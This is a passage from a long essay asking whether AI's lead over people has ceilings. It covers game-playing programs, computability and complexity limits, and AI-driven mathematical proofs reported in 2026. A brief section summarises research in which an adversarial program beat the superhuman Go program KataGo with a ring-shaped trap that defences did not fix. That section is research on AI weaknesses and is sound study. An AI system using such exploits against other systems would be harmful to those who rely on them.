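| 16 | 50 points | up to 12 |
| 17 | 46 points | up to 4.5 |
| 18 | 46 points | 4 |
| 19 (September 2026) | 44 points | over 3 |

These are the developers' headline figures, possibly from different test conditions, so small differences mean little. But someone looking only at the middle column would conclude that progress had hardly slowed.

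Whether extra strength brings diminishing returns depends on what it is used for. Another 400 points would barely change a program's results against Carlsen on even terms, because he already loses almost every game, but they could decide a championship against a rival program 50 points behind. Felten's narrower conclusion, that an intelligence explosion does not follow "unquestionably" from Good's argument, holds up, but the chess graph is weak evidence about how likely such an explosion is.

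### Checkers and Go

In checkers, one person already played almost perfectly. Marion Tinsley lost only a handful of games in over 40 years, and when he played the program Chinook in 1992, he won four games, lost two and drew 33. In 2007 Chinook's creator, Jonathan Schaeffer, and colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. They worked backwards from positions with few pieces left and forwards from the start, checking only as many lines as they needed to show that neither side can force a win. The best checkers program can already get that draw from the starting position, and no player, however intelligent, can do better against perfect play. A similar proof for chess, which has more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions, is far out of reach.

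Go leaves programs much more room to improve on human play. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 4–1 in 2016. Go's handicap system lets the weaker player start with extra stones on the board. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, two stones and still won.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. Ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Its main trick was to let KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surround the group. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick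 and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

This weakness was hard to fix. In 2024 members of the same team tested three defences, including repeated training against new attackers and a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers still won most of their games against each one, even though the programs were far stronger than people. Go programs have improved since then, so today's may be harder to fool.

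### What carries over to other domains?

Understanding AI's essay argues that programs could keep improving at chess because its rules are simple and both players see everything, while inventing something or running a company requires knowledge that people can only get by trying things out. Thomas Edison, for example, tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. The need for such experiments is a good reason not to generalise from chess to business or war. It is a much weaker objection for mathematics or codebreaking, where the rules are also known and a solver can do most of the work on a computer.

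Games leave less room for a growing lead than mathematics does. A chess program always starts from the same position, and a good enough opponent can hold it to a draw, whereas a mathematician who has settled one question can move on to a harder one and has no improving opponent to beat. The draws between top chess programs are therefore no sign that mathematics will level off too.

But games also have an advantage that many harder domains lack. The rules decide who won, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn instantly from each result. A proof checker can give similar feedback in mathematics once someone has stated the theorem precisely, but nobody can test a new drug that way. Even with perfect feedback, KataGo missed a threat that an amateur could learn to set up, although it had learned to judge millions of positions better than any professional. A solver can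 be far above people on average and still fail badly on problems unlike those it practised on.

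## Can a formal domain be proved to have no ceiling?

Checkers has a ceiling because the game is finite. Schaeffer's team searched enough of it to establish the result of perfect play. An infinite supply of questions doesn't by itself mean that mathematics has no ceiling. There are infinitely many sums, and a child who has learned long addition can do any of them, given enough paper. A domain has no ceiling if every solver fails at some problem that a more able one could handle. Logicians have known since the 1930s that this is true of both mathematics and programming. Their theorems don't show whether the problems that always remain include any that people want solved.

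### Questions that no single program can settle

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine whether every program will eventually stop or run forever. A version of his argument covers solvers that may give no answer in some cases. Let A be any such solver whose answers are never wrong. We can write a program D that takes another program's text, uses A to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. If A gives no answer, D runs forever.

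When D is given its own text, it runs forever if A answers "stops" and stops if A answers "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, and A is never wrong, so A gives no answer and D runs forever. Anyone who trusts A can conclude this by the same reasoning, but A can't work it out. Adding that fact to A makes a slightly more able solver, and the same construction works against the new solver. Predicting which programs stop therefore has no ceiling, in the strongest sense of "unbounded" set out earlier.

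In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost everything else about a program's behaviour. He considered any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. He proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Printing a password is one example. To find out whether a program P stops, we could write a program Q that runs P silently and prints the password if P finishes. Q prints the password exactly when P stops, so a perfect detector of password-printing programs would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. But programmers rarely need a detector that works on every program. They can write their own programs so that the answer is easy to prove.

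One added fact is a tiny improvement, and the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó defined in 1962, give a better idea of how much is left to find. They concern Turing machines, minimal computers with a fixed number of internal states and a tape on which they read and write 0s and 1s. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. Anyone who knew BB(n) could find out whether any n-state machine stops from a blank tape by running it for that many steps. No program can settle this for every machine, so no program can compute BB(n) for every n, and the numbers eventually outgrow any sequence that a program can compute.

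The first four busy beaver numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge gave a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine that stops runs longer. By mid-2025, a contributor known as mxdys had shown that BB(6) is larger than a tower of powers 2^2^2^… whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

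Some of these machines encode questions that mathematicians asked long before Turing. A 27-state machine stops exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. A 744-state machine stops exactly if the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how the primes are distributed, is false. An Anthropic mathematician unveiled a proof of the hypothesis, made with Claude's help, on 20 November 2026, according to Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), so that machine never stops. In 2023 Johannes Riebel described a 745-state machine that stops exactly if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If they don't, those axioms can't prove that the machine runs forever, and so can't determine BB(745).

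Each solver has a limit on this scale. If programs and Busy Beaver machines are measured in the same units, a program of size n can't work out BB(m) once m is more than a little larger than n. If it could, it could be turned into a machine of size m that outlasts every machine of size m, including itself, which is impossible. To get further, a solver needs new information, such as new axioms, not just more time to think.

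### Shorter proofs and faster programs

New axioms can also shorten proofs of things a solver could already prove. Kurt Gödel announced this result, his speed-up theorem, in 1936. Let S be a consistent system of axioms (one that never proves both a sentence and its opposite) that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. For any chosen number n, let G be the sentence "This sentence has no proof in S shorter than n symbols."

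1. If S had such a short proof of G, then G would be false. Checking the short proof symbol by symbol would then give a proof in S that G is false. S would prove both G and its opposite, which a consistent system can't do. So there is no short proof, and G is true.
2. S can still prove G, by listing every string shorter than n symbols and checking that none of them is a proof of G. This takes far more than n symbols, and by step 1 no proof in S can take fewer than n.
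3. Step 1 is itself a proof of G, and a formal version would be fairly short. It relies on one assumption that S can't prove, which is that S is consistent. Adding this assumption as an axiom gives a stronger system, S⁺, in which G has a short proof.

If n is a googolplex, a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, the proof in S has more symbols than the observable universe has atoms. The proof in S⁺ hardly grows, since "googolplex" has a short definition. For every computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of S has a proof of k symbols in S⁺ but no proof of f(k) symbols or fewer in S. S⁺ can't prove its own consistency either, so adding that as an axiom shortens some proofs again, and this step can be repeated without end.

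These savings come from accepting an axiom, which a person can do as easily as a machine. Accepting it is also risky, because nobody can use S to confirm that S is consistent. A result about proofs within a single system is better evidence that a stronger searcher can keep pulling ahead. No program can calculate, from the length of a theorem, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a program could decide whether any statement is provable by checking every proof up to that limit, which Turing's work rules out. There are therefore infinitely many theorems whose shortest proofs are extraordinarily long compared with the theorems themselves.

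G is an odd sentence that nobody would want to prove for its own sake. In 1987 George Boolos gave a less contrived example, an inference of a few lines about a fast-growing function. Its proof takes about a page in second-order logic, which allows statements about all properties of things, but in ordinary first-order logic the proof would be too long to fit in the universe. Boolos did, however, design the inference to show this difference in length.

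Programs have a speed-up theorem too. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some computable problems have no fastest program. For any size of improvement we choose in advance, such as from T steps to log₂ T steps, he showed how to construct a yes-or-no problem for which every correct program can be improved by that much on all but finitely many inputs. The improved program can then be improved by the same amount, and so on without end. In 1971 Blum added that no program can reliably find these improvements, so finding them seems well suited to an intelligence that keeps growing.

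But a running time must be enormous before its logarithm can be taken repeatedly. On inputs n bits long, even the improved programs eventually take more than 2^n steps, 2^(2^n) steps, or any taller tower of the same kind, so none would finish on a large input within a human lifetime.

Improvements of this size are also impossible for any problem with a fast *verifier*, a procedure that tests a proposed answer without having to find it. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a program that solves every such problem by running all possible programs side by side and testing whatever they produce. A program L bits long gets about 2^−L of the time. Apart from the time spent on testing, Levin's program is slower than the best program by a factor that stays constant however large the problem grows. If the best program is 1,000 bits long, that factor is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. This limits how much better a method can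 get as problems grow, but a solver who can find the best program without trying them all still has an enormous advantage.

### How search slows a stronger solver down

Extra computing power adds very little to a search that doubles with each extra unit, such as trying all 2^n combinations of n yes-or-no choices. With better methods, it goes much further:

| Steps needed for a problem of size n | What a thousandfold increase in computing adds |
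|---|---|
| 2^n | 10 units |
| 1.307^n | 26 units |
| n³ | Problems 10 times larger |
| n² | Problems 32 times larger |

How often exhaustive search is necessary depends largely on the P versus NP problem, the open question of whether two classes of problems are the same. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives jigsaws and Sudoku as examples of NP problems. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel raised a version of the question about proofs, asking how quickly a machine could find out whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. If the time grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, a machine could replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions.

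Axios reported that P versus NP was still open in late November 2026. Scott Aaronson, a leading complexity theorist, has said he is 96% confident that P and NP differ, according to Xataka's *La IA ha encontrado nuevas pistas para uno de los grandes problemas*. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that in November, after AI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

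A proof that P = NP might not be useful, since a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is impractical even when n is 10. A method that was fast in practice could narrow the gap between solvers, because anyone with a copy could find any solution they could check. If P ≠ NP, some problems are hard for every solver in the worst case, but a stronger solver might still do far better on other cases.

The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, was disproved in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a standard NP problem, which is to decide whether a list of conditions can all hold at once when each condition involves up to three of n true-or-false variables. The hypothesis was that every method for 3-SAT takes at least c^n steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than 1. So much research relied on it that one professor,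 Daniel Lokshtanov, said about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced AI-written refutations of the exponential time hypothesis on 26 October. OpenAI's method can also count all the solutions using little memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, gives its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). The computer-checked version covers a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

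The practical gain is tiny. The best earlier method took about 1.307^n steps. If we take Aaronson's formula literally, with natural logarithms and no hidden constants, the new method becomes faster only beyond about 1.1 million variables, where both methods need more than 10^130,000 steps. Ryan Williams, an MIT researcher who had long doubted the hypothesis, calls the refutation "still a theoretical result" in AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), though he thinks it could lead to much more efficient methods.

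Researchers had believed in this limit for 27 years without a proof, and most other claims that a search can't be shortened are also unproved. One reason is that a fast method doesn't have to search. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) gives the example of looking for a large group of people in a network who all know each other. For all anyone has proved, a strange pattern among certain numbers calculated from the network might reveal the answer. Proving that a problem is hard means ruling out every such shortcut. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes meta-complexity, a subfield that studies why this is so difficult.

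For computers built from ordinary logic gates, the best lower bounds on problems of this kind used to be proportional to the length of the input, n. Williams and Or Zamir noticed that a November paper by OpenAI contained a proof that checking a list for duplicates takes at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. OpenAI had used the result as a step towards something else without mentioning its importance. Proving P ≠ NP by counting gates would require a bound that outgrows n², n³ and every other power of n.

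### Does worst-case difficulty matter in practice?

The writer Ramez Naam has argued that AI won't improve itself explosively because better designs take increasing effort to find. If designing an intelligence of level N takes N² units of effort, he calculates, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. He overlooks that the team, at level 1, has already built an AI at level 2. Suppose that took a year. The AI works twice as fast, so in a year it can put in twice the effort and reach level 2.83. Later generations reach 3.36 and 3.67 and level off at 4. Naam is right that progress stops in this model, but only because the computing power is fixed. If it doubled with each generation, intelligence would keep rising.

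In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern considers the argument that computational complexity limits AI's advantage, and thinks nearly every step fails. According to that argument, most important tasks are computationally hard, so even the best solver can handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals. Those cases bring only slightly larger rewards, which add up to small consequences. But the difficulty usually concerns exact answers in the worst case, while people mostly want good answers to ordinary cases.

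In the travelling salesman problem, a solver looks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Finding the exact answer is extremely hard in the worst case, yet researchers have solved an example with 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest one. Programs for problems like 3-SAT handle planning tasks with millions of variables, even though a method that refuted the exponential time hypothesis could still be too slow to use at that size in the worst case. A solver can also change the problem, for instance by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that robots always know where they are.

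Chess is an even better counterexample, because its difficulty has been proved. On boards of unlimited size, perfect play takes exponential time, so faster hardware adds very little to the size of board a program can play perfectly. Yet on the ordinary board, programs are strong enough to give grandmasters a knight's head start. A lead can therefore be huge in results even if it looks small when measured by problem size.

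A commenter in the LessWrong thread *complexity no bar to ai* objects that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially for approximate answers to average cases. For example, sorting a list is easy and simulating quantum mechanics is hard. The objection seems right, which makes the claim in *10 quick takes about AGI* that complexity theory has nothing practical to offer about the limits of AI too strong. Approximation also has limits. In autumn 2026 OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns simple equations that each link two unknowns. Even when some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1% is as hard as any problem in NP.

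The proof has a consequence for the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that guarantees, on average over its random choices, at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links. The proof implies that if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage on every network. By this measure people reached the ceiling three decades ago, although a better solver may still do better on the networks that come up in practice.

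Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large effects, because they compound and because an AI can run many copies of itself. In a race to be first, a narrow lead can decide who wins. It matters much less when a rival can easily make the problem harder, for example when each unit a defender adds to the problem doubles the search needed to solve it.

Some of the most useful computing tasks now have proved ceilings. Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers, the operation that dominates the training of AI, takes about n³ steps with the schoolbook method. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* explains how OpenAI showed in October that better methods can bring the exponent as close as anyone likes to 2.25, and in November that it can't go lower. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims instead that the exponent is 2. If OpenAI's result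 stands, a superintelligence could still find versions that run faster on real hardware, but it could never get the exponent below 2.25.

The fast Fourier transform, which breaks signals into their component frequencies, takes about n log n steps for a signal of n samples. Root.cz reports that OpenAI found a method that takes about n√log n steps and proved that the number of steps can't grow more slowly for any method of the same general type. For a signal with a million samples, the new method would take about 4.5 times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors.

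Any fixed computer also has a ceiling. A machine with M bits of memory has only 2^M possible starting states, so it can run only finitely many programs, and one of them must be the best on any given measure. For one gigabyte of memory, the number of starting states has about 2.4 billion digits. Counting the states shows that a best program exists, but not how far it would outperform a person or today's AI.

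The same is true of mathematics that anybody could use. Only finitely many theorems have proofs of under a billion symbols, so a solver limited to such proofs would eventually run out. The theorems of Turing, Gödel and Blum guarantee an endless supply of problems only if there is no limit on size. That open-ended part of mathematics certainly exists, and the Riemann hypothesis shows that at least one question about whether a machine stops is worth answering, but no theorem guarantees that useful questions will keep turning up there. In practice, it matters more how many valuable results with manageably short proofs people have missed, and we can learn that only by looking for them.

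## How far has AI moved past human mathematicians?

In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave AI developers a week to solve ten research-level questions, which mathematicians had chosen so that the answers were unlikely to be in any model's training data. The models solved over half of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. That leaves the benchmark little room to measure further progress, though many mathematical problems remain unsolved.

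A better measure now is how many previously unsolved problems AI solves. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that settle 372 major open problems, by the count in Lance Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026). Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote that if the proofs held up, his field had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. He also wrote that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it. If his count of 372 covers all the successes, it failed on more than 3,300 others. Those failures show how much mathematics was still beyond the AI, but they don't put people ahead, since nobody else had solved these problems either.

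### Can a fluid reach infinite speed?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. For a fluid that nobody can compress, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f

where u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (its resistance to flowing) and f any outside force. The term (u·∇)u describes the fluid carrying its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion in a small region. The viscosity term spreads it out again. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite after a finite time. Mathematicians call the second possibility blowup. Real water can't move infinitely fast, so blowup would mean that the equations stop describing water at some point before then.

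Conservation of energy doesn't rule out blowup. If a whirl shrinks to half its size in every direction while its speed doubles, each drop in it has four times the energy, but the whirl has an eighth of the volume, so its total energy halves. If this repeats, each step takes a quarter as long as the one before, so infinitely many steps fit into a finite time. Viscosity might still prevent blowup. Its effect is proportional to speed divided by size squared, while the concentrating effect is proportional to speed squared divided by size. In this example both grow eightfold at every step, so general arguments about energy and friction can't settle whether blowup happens.

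The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B require a proof that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. C and D require an example of breakdown and allow a smooth outside force. An example that needs a force therefore solves the prize problem without refuting A or B.

OpenAI gave A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others, along with some easier problems. One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that blowup can happen with no outside force. They added a localised ripple to a smooth flow, showed that the flow amplifies it, and repeated this at one scale after another.

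OpenAI then concentrated on Navier–Stokes, with around 10,000 agents working at a time, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, they had a proof that a fluid driven by a smooth force can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The Portuguese-language explainer *Navier-Stokes* describes how the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that narrows and stretches as it speeds up. A smooth force can't cause blowup by itself, so the fluid's own motion has to supply the rest of the acceleration. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

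People had already found the general route. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blowups with an outside force in related equations. Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic built on that work with the help of AI. They found a forced blowup for the Euler equations, and rumours about their work prompted OpenAI to try the Millennium problems. OpenAI denies that it also used their ideas, but this is disputed.

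On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. This answered the question that OpenAI's proof had left open. Their proof also has a version that a computer can check.

### A change of sign

The *determinant* of a 2 × 2 grid of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. Its *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger grids, both add up every product that takes one number from each row and each column, but the determinant gives half the products a minus sign and the permanent doesn't. If a 1 in the grid means that a worker can do a job and a 0 means that she can't, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job that she can do.

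A 13 × 13 grid has over six billion such products. The determinant's minus signs let products cancel in ways that allow shortcuts, so a computer can find it in about two thousand steps. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the permanent. For a 100 × 100 grid, the determinant takes about a million steps, while the best known method for the permanent takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰.

In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that a computer can evaluate with polynomially many additions and multiplications. VNP contains both VP and the permanent, so the two classes differ if the permanent is outside VP. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP differ.

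Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some positive constant c, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). This bound eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, but very slowly. If c were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, it would overtake n³ only for grids with more than 134 million rows, and n¹⁰ only for grids with more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, so it grows even more slowly. The number of steps actually needed could lie anywhere between these bounds and 2ⁿ.

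The method surprised specialists more than the answer did, since most already believed the conjecture. Researchers in a programme founded by Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had been working on the question with advanced algebraic geometry since 2001, but neither proof uses their approach. Anthropic's proof starts from a tool of Volker Strassen's for comparing how the work in computations grows when many copies are combined, and uses it to split the problem into two cases. It settles one with an argument about the rank of grids (how many simple pieces it takes to build them) and the other with diagonalization, the trick behind Turing's program that does the opposite of whatever a solver predicts.

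In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) writes that OpenAI's proof looks similar. Both proofs first compress the problem in some highly non-trivial way and then diagonalize. Aaronson thinks the diagonalization lets them avoid a barrier from the 1990s, when Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that a large family of methods can't prove results like P ≠ NP if strong cryptography exists. He also says he has understood little of the proofs so far.

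People seem to have had a much smaller part here than in the Navier–Stokes work. Anthropic's 70-page paper lists an internal research version of Claude as its author. Root.cz reports that three independently written programs checked the Lean version. But according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its notes that no human mathematician had checked the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant, because a proof checker can confirm only that it follows from the axioms.

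### The Riemann hypothesis

Three days before the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. For example, there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of their number is off by less than 20 billion.

Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes choosing the direction, to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting. Near the end, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me". The result was about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, with no conventional paper.

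The groups that maintain Lean and its main library of theorems confirmed the proof the next day. They checked that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and relies on no extra assumptions, and they ran it through several independent checkers. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

### Speed, depth and intelligibility

These results mix three kinds of lead. An AI may reach in days what people would have reached in decades. It may find ideas that people would never have reached. Or it may produce proofs that experts can't absorb, whether or not the ideas are deep.

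Speed is the easiest to establish. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or 440 working years for one person. The real total may be lower, since some agents may have started later. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (fragments of words) on the way to their proof, according to figures the programmer Simon Willison quotes. At the public prices Willison uses, that output would cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI says its models worked for an average of three hours on each of the October results, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

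A lead of this kind can keep growing as long as computing power does, but it doesn't have to involve ideas that people couldn't have had. Benjamin Antieau, a mathematician at Northwestern University, was amazed by the Navier–Stokes feat, but said in The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) that the agents were following a programme that other mathematicians had developed over many years.

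Depth is much harder to judge, because it depends on what people would have found without AI. It seems they could have found the October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the full one. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that the proof uses many things people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University later said he had reduced the argument from 49 pages to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. That specialists missed such a short argument for decades strongly suggests that the whole difficulty was in finding it.

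Other results are better candidates for depth. Keating's first impression was that the full Riemann proof uses completely different ideas. Another candidate is OpenAI's lower bound of 2.25 on the exponent of matrix multiplication. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, had thought that 2.25 might be the right answer, but he admits in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

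Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford said in September that AI was still not making the creative leaps that produce new mathematics. He said this before the October and November results, so it may be out of date. Root.cz reports that several of the new results in complexity theory share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (grids of numbers with more than two dimensions). This suggests that AI is building methods as well as solving isolated problems.

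A rival proof may help show whether AI went beyond what mathematicians could have done on the Riemann hypothesis or only proved it sooner. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete draft of over 900 pages, which he had worked on for nearly 12 years without AI. His former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, considers it credible, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), though Masullo says it still has a number of problems. If he can fix them, people were within a few years of proving the hypothesis, and AI's lead on this problem was mainly one of speed. If he can't, the case that AI went further than people could is stronger, though it would still rest on a guess about what later mathematicians would have found.

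P versus NP is another test, and specialists disagree about it. Aaronson now suspects that a proof is close. Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine", and he compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). His technical reason is that VP ≠ VNP concerns computers that can only add and multiply, which may be much weaker than real ones. Formulas built from addition and multiplication are also easier to analyse. You can test whether one always gives zero by plugging in random numbers, and the answer will almost certainly be right. The matching question for true-or-false formulas, whether any input makes one true, is as hard as any problem in NP.

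One reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow would have to be equally confident that people couldn't settle the question in centuries. That reply is strong if AI's speed keeps producing new ideas, but much weaker if AI mostly exhausts existing ones. Fortnow is right that VP ≠ VNP provides no route to P ≠ NP, but I would not put much weight on the phrase "in my lifetime", because this autumn has cast doubt on experts' judgment of what is out of reach.

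The Riemann proof is the clearest example of the third kind of lead, in proofs that experts can't absorb. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line and worked 2,000 hours a year would need over 23 years to read it. Alpöge admits to not yet understanding all of its arguments. Conrad criticised Alpöge for releasing it in that state, and the Fields medallist James Maynard called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

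But the length of a Lean file is a poor measure of how hard the ideas are. In September Claude finished a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and about 13 million lines, NDTV reports. Number theorists have understood a proof since the 1990s. Alpöge expects others to simplify the Riemann proof massively, and Radziwiłł's half page shows that this can happen within weeks.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, ranked three of the November results by how well people had "digested" them. He put the Euler blowup first, because it already had a proof written for human readers, and the Riemann result last. According to Superinteressante, Tao calls the knowledge that surrounds a proof the "penumbra". Mathematicians who spend years on a problem learn why other approaches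 fail and which steps matter, and they include some of this in what they write, but a file of Lean code can be entirely correct and contain almost none of it.

Aaronson thinks it might take years to understand the new solutions, though he now assumes that proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic are correct unless he hears otherwise. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman also believes Lean-checked results, but points out in Proofs and Prompts that believing them is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

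### Is solving problems the point?

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that companies harm mathematics when they race to solve famous problems as a benchmark. According to The Straits Times, Tao, one of the signatories, wrote that such a victory comes "at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed".

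The Riemann hypothesis shows why the proxy used to work. In March, Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. When people had to find the proof themselves, they had to learn the mathematics behind it, but with AI they can get the answer without learning it.

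The declaration's argument is weaker where people mainly need the answer. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and all of those theorems are now established, whether or not anyone understands why. Engineers and codebreakers can also use a correct method they couldn't have found. Understanding matters more for deciding what to ask next, and AI may get better at that as well.

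In *After Math*, a guest post on Tao's blog, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. Those games are a better guide to what could happen to mathematicians than to mathematics itself. If machines became far better than people at every mathematical task, including building and explaining theories, nobody would need human mathematicians for their results. Mathematicians could still do mathematics for its own sake, as people still play chess, and they would have much better teachers.

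For now, mathematicians still have plenty to do. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had once spent about two years on the problem. The three researchers wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas with minimal human help. Their own work was to check, simplify and clearly explain the argument. Tao worries about younger mathematicians, who may lose years of work when an AI solves their problem first. According to Bumiller, in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, Tao and others want universities to respond with more human-centred training and tougher oral examinations that require students to show they understand their own proofs.

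## Will the supply of software flaws run out?

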